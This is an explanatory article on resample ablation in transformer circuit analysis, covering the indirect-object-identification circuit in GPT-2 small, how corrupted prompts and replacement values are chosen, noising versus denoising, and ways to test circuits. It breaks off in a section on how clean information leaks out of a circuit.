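# Resample ablation in transformer circuit analysis

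## What resample ablation does and the parts of a transformer it acts on

Resample ablation is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They start with a proposal that a small set of the model's parts carries out a particular behaviour. They then run the model on a prompt that shows the behaviour, but replace the output of every part outside the set with that part's output on a different prompt. If the behaviour survives, then for this pair of prompts it did not depend on what the replaced parts normally compute about the original one. If it breaks, the proposal is probably incomplete, though the substituted outputs can also cause a failure by disrupting the rest of the model.

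The usual test case is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the clean input "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". A corrupted input is a second prompt, usually of the same form, that changes the information the behaviour depends on, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Nothing the model computes on this second prompt contains information about Mary. So if a researcher replaces the outputs of most of the model's parts with their outputs on the corrupted input, and the model still assigns "Mary" a higher probability than the other names, the information about Mary must have passed through the parts that were left unchanged.

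### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and one run from tokens to logits is called a forward pass. GPT-2 small first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. These vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP block.

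An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position $i$ it computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over that position and the earlier ones, and its output there is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed in training. The weights come from matching a query vector, computed at position $i$, against a key vector at each position $j$. What the head then carries across is the value vector, $W_V x_j$. A head therefore has three inputs (query, key and value), and a researcher can interfere with each of them separately. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network of its own that works on one position at a time, so it can transform information but cannot move it along the sentence.

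Heads and MLP blocks do not pass their results directly to one another. Each adds its output to a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and later components read from that sum. Just before the model computes its logits, the stream at a given position holds

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{j} h_{l,j} + m_l\Big),$$

with $x_0$ the embedded input, $h_{l,j}$ the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. They also explain why a single head is a legitimate unit. Textbook descriptions stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Cut that matrix into one block per head, and the product turns out to be a plain sum of separate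 head outputs.

Resample ablation relies on the residual stream being a sum, which lets a researcher replace one component's term with another without directly changing the remaining terms. But later components rescale the stream (layer normalisation) and pass it through nonlinear functions, so replacing one term can change what all of them compute.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

The same structure can be drawn as a graph. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a version in which the nodes are the individual heads, the MLP blocks, the embedded input and the final output, which makes 158 nodes for GPT-2 small. An edge is the contribution of one node's output to the input of one later node. Since everything a component writes stays in the sum, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. For example, the output of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting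 from zero) enters the query of head 9.9 through one edge and the final sum through another. Replacing a node changes all its outgoing edges at once, whereas after replacing a single edge, the node's other outgoing edges still carry the clean output.

A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour, and its complement is everything outside it. The units here are whole components, whereas earlier work on image models used the word for finer-grained networks of features, which are directions in activation space that researchers could interpret.

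$M(x)$ is the full model's output on a clean input $x$, and $C(x, \tilde{x})$ is its output on $x$ when everything outside the circuit $C$ takes its values from a run on a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$. If the circuit is the whole model, nothing is replaced and $C(x, \tilde{x}) = M(x)$. If the circuit is empty, every contribution comes from the corrupted run and the output is $M(\tilde{x})$. A useful circuit is small and still gives an output close to $M(x)$.

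### The circuit for indirect object identification

Completing the John-and-Mary sentence is an example of indirect object identification (IOI). The opening clause names two people, the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the correct completion is the other person's name, the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, to find which attention heads in GPT-2 small perform this task.

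Wang and colleagues measured success mainly by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The task is still used as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it uses a stricter criterion, such as requiring the correct name to outscore every other token. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, which leaves about half the probability for other tokens.

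The model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven groups implement roughly this procedure.

| Group | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
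| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
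| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

(The abstract in the conference listing of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, but the full paper's table has these 26.)

Twenty-six heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position and keep it only at the position where it performs its function.

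"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) backwards from the logits. It first identifies the heads whose output directly changes the logit difference, then the heads that change what those heads attend to, and so on towards the input. At each step, it runs the model on an IOI sentence and replaces one head's contribution along a chosen path with that head's contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. This method, called path patching, is resample ablation restricted to particular paths. To evaluate the whole circuit, however, the paper replaces everything outside it with average activations, so its headline scores for the circuit are not resample-ablation scores.

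The evidence behind the labels varies, but it is good for the name movers. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. In a copying test run on their weights with names in general, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. To test the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of all four from a version of each sentence with the two opening names swapped, and put them into the run on the original. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model now favoured "John" over "Mary". The repeated name was John in both versions, and only its earlier position differed. These heads therefore pass on where the repeated name stood. Further tests of the same kind showed that they also pass on which name it was, though this has less effect.

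Other labels are less precise. Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because their attention spreads over several words. The eight backup heads are those that passed an arbitrary threshold of 2% after they removed the name movers. One of the eight, 9.7, lowers scores instead of raising them.

The circuit also contains no MLP blocks, because Wang and colleagues left these running normally. Knocking out any single MLP block except the first did little harm. But knocking out every block after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, and the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore describe how names and positions move through the model, assuming the MLP blocks run normally.

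### Where the method came from

Several groups arrived at the same basic operation around 2020 while studying different questions. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from mediation analysis in medical statistics, which separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may act on a patient directly, and it may also cause a headache for which the patient takes aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the GPT-2 model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of that change runs through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes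 when the prompt has "man". The resulting change in the ratio, which they called the indirect effect, is what a patching experiment on that neuron measures.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, intervened on a network's internal states to test whether it follows a particular algorithm for inferences that involve negation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the general method and called it interchange intervention. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes the sum of the first two and stores it at some location. The test is to run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the contents of that location, and put them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change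 from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Checking for this exact new answer is more informative than only seeing the old answer disappear. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the operation to recursive cases, where the inserted value itself comes from a run with an intervention in it.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how models recall facts, corrupts the input without using a second prompt. The researcher adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly, and then puts clean activations back to see which ones restore the correct answer (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

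The phrase "resampling ablation" appears in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), which presents a way to test whole hypotheses about a model's mechanism. Chan and colleagues argue that when people say a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information about the particular input that the task needs. People rarely mean that the model would run just as well with the component deleted or filled with huge numbers. In Chan and colleagues' view, the direct test is to replace the component's activation with its activation on another input, picked at random from the dataset. The new values are ones the component really produces, which zeros and averages need not be, but they have no link to the correct answer.

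### What the names mean

The terminology is inconsistent because it has so many origins. Heimersheim and Nanda first list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. They then contrast patching with ablation, which they describe as setting activations to zero. In their table of techniques, "resample ablation" refers only to noising, which means running the model on the clean input and inserting corrupted activations to see what breaks. Denoising does the reverse, running the model on the corrupted input and inserting clean activations to see what is restored. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe ablating a component as simulating the model with that component disabled, which leaves open what should replace it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso class resample ablation as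 one kind of interchange intervention.

Authors also differ on how random the replacement must be to count as "resampled". Chan and colleagues draw it at random. Much of the work on IOI instead pairs each clean sentence with a corrupted one that has the same place and object but different names, and many authors call this resample ablation too.

Activation patching here means overwriting an activation in one forward pass with a value saved from another, in either direction and for any purpose. Resample ablation is the type of activation patching that removes information. The model runs on the clean input, and the researcher replaces the output of the part under test with the output that part gave on a corrupted input. The term applies whether the researcher matches the corrupted input to the clean one or draws it at random.

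## Choosing the corrupted inputs and the replacement values

Resample ablation removes only the information that differs between the clean and corrupted inputs. A component outputs $a(x)$ on the clean input $x$ and $a(\tilde{x})$ on the corrupted input $\tilde{x}$. If the two inputs agree on everything the component responds to, then $a(x) = a(\tilde{x})$ and the replacement changes nothing, however important the component is. In the IOI sentences, for example, some part of GPT-2 small must determine that the next word should be a name. Both prompts end in "gave a drink to", so a component that determines this from the ending gives the same output on both, and a circuit can leave it out without changing the result.

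Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count this as an advantage because it lets researchers isolate a narrow task and ignore things like generic grammar processing. But the choice of corrupted input also partly defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give an example from IOI. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the indirect object above a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object outright.

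### Corrupted prompts for three tasks

Researchers have corrupted the IOI sentence in several ways, and each removes something different:

| Version | Prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | |
| Swapped name | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which of the two names occurs twice |
| New opening names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to | The names available for copying, and whether any name repeats |
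| Three unrelated names (ABC) | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | All the names, and whether any name repeats |

The swapped version is a valid IOI sentence with "John" as its answer, so activations from it push the model towards "John". The ABC version has no correct answer, so its activations remove the evidence for "Mary" without adding any for "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that GPT-2 small gives the original answer a probability of 0.48 on clean sentences, 0.03 after the swap and 0.0005 on the ABC version, which no longer contains that name. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses another variant, with a third name in place of the repeated one.

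For the greater-than task, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2023, a typical clean input is "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". The model should continue with two digits above 45. The standard corrupted input changes 1745 to 1701, which keeps the event, the century and the wording the same but makes almost any ending correct. A year such as 1790 would be a poor choice because its activations would favour endings from 91 to 99, which are also correct for 1745. A circuit could then score well using information from the corrupted prompt.

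A corrupted input can easily miss its intended target, as multiple-choice questions show. Some of the corrupted questions in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues change only the answer symbols or their order. *Query Circuits* objects to pairs that relabel the options from A, B, C, D to 1, 2, 3, 4, because the resulting circuits consist mostly of edges that match labels. This follows from the principle, since the question and the options are the same in both prompts and the components that compute which option is right therefore give roughly the same output on both. Replacing those outputs has little effect, so the search discards the components, although they do the part of the task that most people would want explained.

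### Matching lengths and positions

A saved activation is a list of vectors, one for each token position, and the usual procedure copies them position by position. If the corrupted prompt has one extra token in its opening clause, every later vector lands one position late. The vector at the second "John" is then replaced with the one from the word before its counterpart in the corrupted prompt. This replacement removes more than the researcher intended and can disrupt later components for reasons unrelated to the task.

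Researchers therefore match prompts by token count rather than word count. The IOI experiments use only single-token names. For the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda kept only years that GPT-2 splits into the century and the last two digits. To study how models recall facts, they collected 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) follows the same rule across four tasks, making the smallest change that breaks the cue while keeping the token length fixed.

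This works well for tasks built from templates. Li and Janson point out that a suitable partner prompt may be hard or impossible to find for more general behaviours, and that even when one exists, researchers have to make a new subjective choice about how to construct it for each task.

### Close pairs and random draws

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research recommend drawing the replacement input at random, which avoids having to construct a paired input. A random draw also removes more information, because the drawn input is independent of the clean one and its activations carry no information about the clean input. A paired input shares the clean input's template, place and object, so its activations may still contain something that helps with the task. Li and Janson reserve the name "resample ablation" for the random version and call the paired version "counterfactual ablation".

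A random draw changes much more than the information under study. The activations it supplies may conflict with those the circuit keeps, and this conflict can make the model fail. Li and Janson's IOI results suggest that this effect is large. They searched for the best circuits under several kinds of ablation and scored them by KL divergence from the full model. At 1,000 edges, their percentages imply that the best circuit under random draws had nearly six times the KL divergence of the best one under ABC pairing.

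When corrupted inputs are drawn at random, the replaced components can all take their values from the same input, or each can use a separate one. Sharing an input keeps the replaced values consistent with one another, while using separate inputs makes the test stricter because it also breaks up combinations of values. Redwood Research considers both options reasonable and takes a middle course by default, in which unimportant components share an input only if they feed the same important component. Its researchers advise against drawing separately for every component, because the inputs to each part of the model should keep some of their normal correlations.

 

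The effect of prompt choice on the resulting circuit seems to vary by task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of corrupting the input to ESM-3, a protein language model, on the task of detecting repeated sequences. The choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, 1,000 examples of one task in different templates produced different circuits, but the clean and corrupted prompts changed together, so the corrupted prompt may not be the cause. *CircuitSteer* (2026) varied only the contrasting prompts, though it uses circuits to steer a model's output and does not use resample ablation. For sycophancy, which was posed as multiple-choice questions, the method failed completely when the contrasting prompts were unrelated web text, because the two sets of prompts no longer shared a format.

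### Zeros, averages and resampled values

A researcher can avoid relying on a second prompt by replacing a component's output with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research give three arguments against both.

They first argue that the model may never produce such values itself. If a component's outputs lie along a curve, their average can lie far from that curve, and the later layers have not been trained to handle values there. They conclude that the effect on measured performance can be arbitrary. Suppose a model that predicts numbers gives larger answers whenever an irrelevant component is set to its average. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, and harmful on data where it usually guesses too low.

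To illustrate the remaining argument, which concerns variation, Chan and colleagues imagine a model with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but when M2 is off it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Setting M2's output to zero triggers this backup, so M2 appears to contribute little. Replacing M2's output with its output on another input does not trigger the backup, so performance falls, which correctly shows that the model was using M2. They concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small do take over when other components are missing.

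Resampling has a bias of its own, however, because one corrupted prompt pushes the output towards that prompt's answer. Miller and colleagues found a clear case in a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Each corrupted prompt named a player of a different sport. When they replaced every component with its average, the model was right about 33% of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they resampled every component, it was right 0% of the time, because it now named the other player's sport. An accuracy of 0% under resampling therefore indicates the presence of wrong information as well as the absence of the right information. (On the IOI circuit, too, they measured lower scores with resampling than with averages.)

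Averaging the results over many corrupted inputs makes the outcome depend less on any one of them. If $f(x, a)$ is the model's output on $x$ when the ablated activation is replaced with $a$, and $a(X')$ is that activation's value on a random input $X'$, then repeated resampling estimates $\mathbb{E}[f(x, a(X'))]$, the average output, whereas mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[a(X')])$, the output at the average value. The two agree if $f$ is linear in $a$, but in a transformer it generally isn't.

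### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson describe the problem as a mixture of two effects. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may clash with the rest of the computation. They want to measure deletion alone, so they look for the constant that does the least damage:

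$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big].$$

Here $M_A(X, a)$ is the model's output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far this output is from the full model's. Gradient descent adjusts $a$, starting from the component's average.

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$. The expected loss of a random replacement is the average of the losses its possible values would give as constants, and no constant gives a lower loss than $a^*$. Any additional loss from using zeros, means or random draws is therefore spoofing by Li and Janson's definition.

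They compared the methods on IOI by ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from ABC pairs, and how large the loss under optimal ablation is as a share of the loss under each method:

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with ABC pairs | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) |
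|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over IOI inputs | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Output on a random IOI input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over ABC inputs | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Output on the paired ABC input | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, more than four-fifths of the damage from a random draw is spoofing, whereas the paired ABC input does little more damage than the best constant. This is good evidence for pairing inputs carefully where a pair exists. The gap widens for whole circuits: at 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than with ABC pairs, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random draws.

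Optimal ablation's low loss comes partly from fitting, since its constants are trained to reproduce the model's output on the task, so the low loss does not by itself make it the better test. Li and Janson also acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use, though they doubt that a model would have many of these for a complex task. The eight backup heads for IOI make that doubt less convincing.

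In the three-module example, a constant that triggers M3 gives a low loss, so optimal ablation would rate M2 as unimportant. That is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without the component. Chan and colleagues instead ask whether the model, as it normally runs, depends on what M2 computes. For that question, the resampled value is the better choice, provided that the corrupted input does not introduce too much information of its own.

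### Token replacement against Gaussian noise

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared the random noise used in causal tracing with what they call symmetric token replacement, which swaps key tokens for similar ones so that the result is still a normal prompt. For IOI, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". In the noise version, they added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the second "John", with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings.

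They then ran GPT-2 small on the corrupted prompt and restored the clean output of one attention head at a time, over 500 prompts. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. This is denoising, the reverse of resample ablation, so the results bear on how to corrupt a prompt and only indirectly on what ablating the same heads would show. They repeated the experiment with the corruption moved to the two names in the opening clause. Measured by logit difference, the detected heads were:

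| Corrupted tokens | Method | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Replacement | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

On this measure the two methods differ by a single head, 3.0. The choice of tokens to corrupt matters far more. Corrupting the second "John" reveals three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, while corrupting the opening names reveals all the name movers and no S-inhibition heads. This is because corrupting the second "John" leaves both names in the opening clause, so restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, is enough to bring "Mary" back. Corrupting the opening names removes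 "Mary" from the prompt, so only the heads whose clean output already contains the copied name can restore it. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend trying several choices of token.

The methods differ more on other measures. With KL divergence, patching with noise failed to identify heads 8.10 and 9.9 and marked 0.10, a duplicate token head, as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda traced this to the noise itself. Under noise, head 0.10 largely stopped attending from the second "John" to the first. The name movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. After the swap, they behaved the same way with the names reversed, but after noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after the swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery) but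 only about half of it after noise (0.49).

Results varied more on other tasks. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers involved in recalling facts stood out two to five times as strongly with noise as with replacement. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave the sharper result for addition and subtraction. On the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly different, though by logit difference three of the five helpful heads are the same (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4). They recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only when no prompt of matching length exists.

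Later work supports their concern about noise but also complicates the case for replacement. In 2024, Li and Janson repeated the fact-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant in place of the subject's embeddings. The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than noise did. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Middle layers, which probably contribute little, recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise.

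Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared token replacement with zero ablation. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, knocking out the entire model by token replacement did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. The difference is probably because a model with every part resampled is the normal model running on another prompt, whereas a model with only the circuit resampled has to combine activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knock-out is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly under token replacement.

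### A model whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows GPT-2's full mechanism, so nobody can check which replacement value gives the right circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used a tiny transformer called X-Proportion, which was built with Tracr, a program that compiles written algorithms into transformer weights without any training. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

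Only two components contribute to the computation. The first MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0. The attention head in the second layer, head 1.0, averages these marks over the characters so far. To do this, it needs each character's position, which it receives through a direct edge from the embedded input. The edge also carries each character's identity, but the head uses only the position from it.

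If the corrupted input is z, w, w, y, x, its correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5. Resampling the edge from the MLP block to the head gives the head the wrong marks, so the model outputs the correct answers for the corrupted input. Resampling the edge from the input to the head doesn't change the outputs, because the head reads only positions from this edge, and those are the same in both inputs. Replacing the values on this edge with zeros removes the positions. If the head then weighted all five characters equally, it would output 2/5 everywhere, which is correct only at the last position.

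The edge from the input therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. This difference had already affected a published comparison, in which Conmy and colleagues used the model in 2023 to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Their reference circuit included the edge, but the algorithms used resampling or approximations to it, so all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on individual edges, compared all three with the correct circuit under resample ablation, and found that each recovered it perfectly.

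Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. For X-Proportion, the researcher has to decide whether tracking position is part of the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model chooses. Their advice on zero ablation is safer in the compiled X-Proportion model than in GPT-2. In the compiled model, the failure is known to occur because the head has lost the positions, but in a trained model it could also occur because zero is a value the later layers never normally receive.

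## Combining the clean and corrupted passes to replace whole components

Once a researcher has chosen a pair of prompts, resample ablation takes three forward passes:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save the output of every component at every position.
2. Run the model on the clean input and record its output for reference.
3. Run the model on the clean input again. At each component to be ablated, ignore what it computes and add its saved output to the residual stream instead. Let every other component run normally on whatever the stream now contains.

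The effect of the ablation is the difference between the results of passes 2 and 3. In pseudocode:

```
def run(tokens, replace={}):
    stream = embed(tokens)
    outputs = {}
    for group in groups:      # heads of layer 0, MLP 0, heads of layer 1, ...
        for c in group:
            outputs[c] = replace[c] if c in replace else c(stream)
        stream = stream + sum(outputs[c] for c in group)
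    return unembed(stream), outputs

_, saved     = run(corrupted)                                  # pass 1
reference, _ = run(clean)                                      # pass 2
patched, _   = run(clean, {c: saved[c] for c in ablated})      # pass 3
```

The first two passes can be reused for every ablation on the same pair of prompts, but each new choice of components needs its own third pass. Testing the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time therefore takes 156 patched passes per pair. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that running a separate pass for each patch is manageable for small models but quickly becomes impractical for large models or finer-grained patches.

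### A worked example with two components

The saved outputs come from a corrupted pass run without intervention. The components that are not replaced recompute their outputs from a residual stream that now mixes clean and corrupted contributions, so they may produce values that occurred in neither original pass.

For example, suppose a toy network's residual stream holds a single number, which starts at the input $x$. The clean input is 2 and the corrupted input is 0. Component A reads the stream and adds a copy of that number. Component B then reads the new total and adds $\max(0, \text{total} - 1)$. The final total is the output.

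| Pass | Start | A adds | B reads | B adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, A replaced | 2 | 0 (saved) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean, B replaced | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 (saved) | 4 |
| Clean, A and B replaced | 2 | 0 (saved) | 2 | 0 (saved) | 2 |

Replacing A lowers the output from 7 to 3, an effect of 4. Half of that is A's own missing contribution. The other half comes from B, which now reads 2 instead of 4 and so adds 1 instead of 3. (Holding B at its clean output would isolate A's direct contribution to the final sum, but that means replacing a single edge.)

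When both components are replaced, B adds its saved value of 0 regardless of what it reads. The separate effects of A and B add up to 7, but the output falls by only 5, because both effects include the 2 that B loses when A is replaced. The output falls only to 2, not to the corrupted output of 0, because the input itself is still clean.

### Noising and denoising

The three-pass procedure above is called noising. Denoising reverses the roles by putting saved clean activations into a run on the corrupted input. Zhang and Nanda explain activation patching in this direction, using "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. If restoring one component's clean output makes the model answer "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt, that component probably carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

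In the toy network, denoising A means starting the stream at 0 and inserting A's clean output of 2. B then reads 2 and adds 1, so the output rises from 0 to 3. The effect of A is therefore 3 by denoising and 4 by noising. The two values differ because B's response to A's contribution depends on what else is in the stream. The effect of B is 3 in both directions.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether the patched activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the chosen pair of prompts.

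*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the more common choice for measuring how much a component matters. Noising is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models. Nanda, however, considers showing that a component is sufficient much stronger evidence than showing that it merely matters. This view is reasonable because many kinds of disruption can break a behaviour, but few would produce a particular correct answer by accident.

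That argument is weaker when the corrupted prompt has its own answer. With the swapped-name prompt, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is negative before patching. A patch that only erased the model's preference for "John" would raise the difference to zero, about halfway to the clean value, without adding any information about "Mary".

Nanda's example uses this swapped-name pair and restores the clean residual stream at one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, restoring it at the second name brings back the preference for "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, this effect shifts to the last word, which fits the role of the S-inhibition heads in those layers.

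For a pair like this one, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are interchangeable because both prompts are valid examples of the task. Swapping the labels turns noising into denoising without changing the patched run. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses this equivalence to study how a model chooses between short-term and long-term options. It denoises each of 160 prompt pairs twice, once towards each answer, which gives the same results as noising and denoising in one direction. The labels cannot be swapped for the ABC prompts because those prompts have no correct answer.

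### Four ways to test a circuit

To test a whole circuit, a researcher must also decide whether to replace the circuit or its complement. Miller and colleagues combine this choice with the choice of direction to get four designs. The last column below gives the result in the toy network if the proposed circuit is A alone and its complement is B. Each run leaves the input unchanged.

| Run on | Replace | With | If the circuit is right, the behaviour should | Toy output |
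|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Circuit | Corrupted values | Break | 7 → 3 |
| Corrupted input | Circuit | Clean values | Return | 0 → 3 |
| Clean input | Complement | Corrupted values | Survive | 7 → 4 |
| Corrupted input | Complement | Clean values | Stay absent | 0 → 3 |

A falls short on all four tests, as it should, because B also contributes to the output.

Corrupting the complement during a clean run is the standard resample-ablation test of a circuit, and its output is the quantity $C(x, \tilde{x})$ defined earlier. Corrupting the circuit instead tests whether the rest of the model can perform the task without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both tests on the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, using 1,000 pairs of clean and ABC prompts and replacing heads at every position. Ablating the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44,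 so the circuit's heads matter more, but the others also have an effect. For comparison, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for the intact model.

### How clean information leaks out of the circuit

Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and corrupting its complement in a clean run both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder, but they differ in which components are fixed and which recompute their outputs. If the researcher restores the circuit, its outputs are fixed at their clean values, but the components outside it still respond to their inputs. Miller and colleagues point out that clean information can then flow through edges that are not in the circuit.

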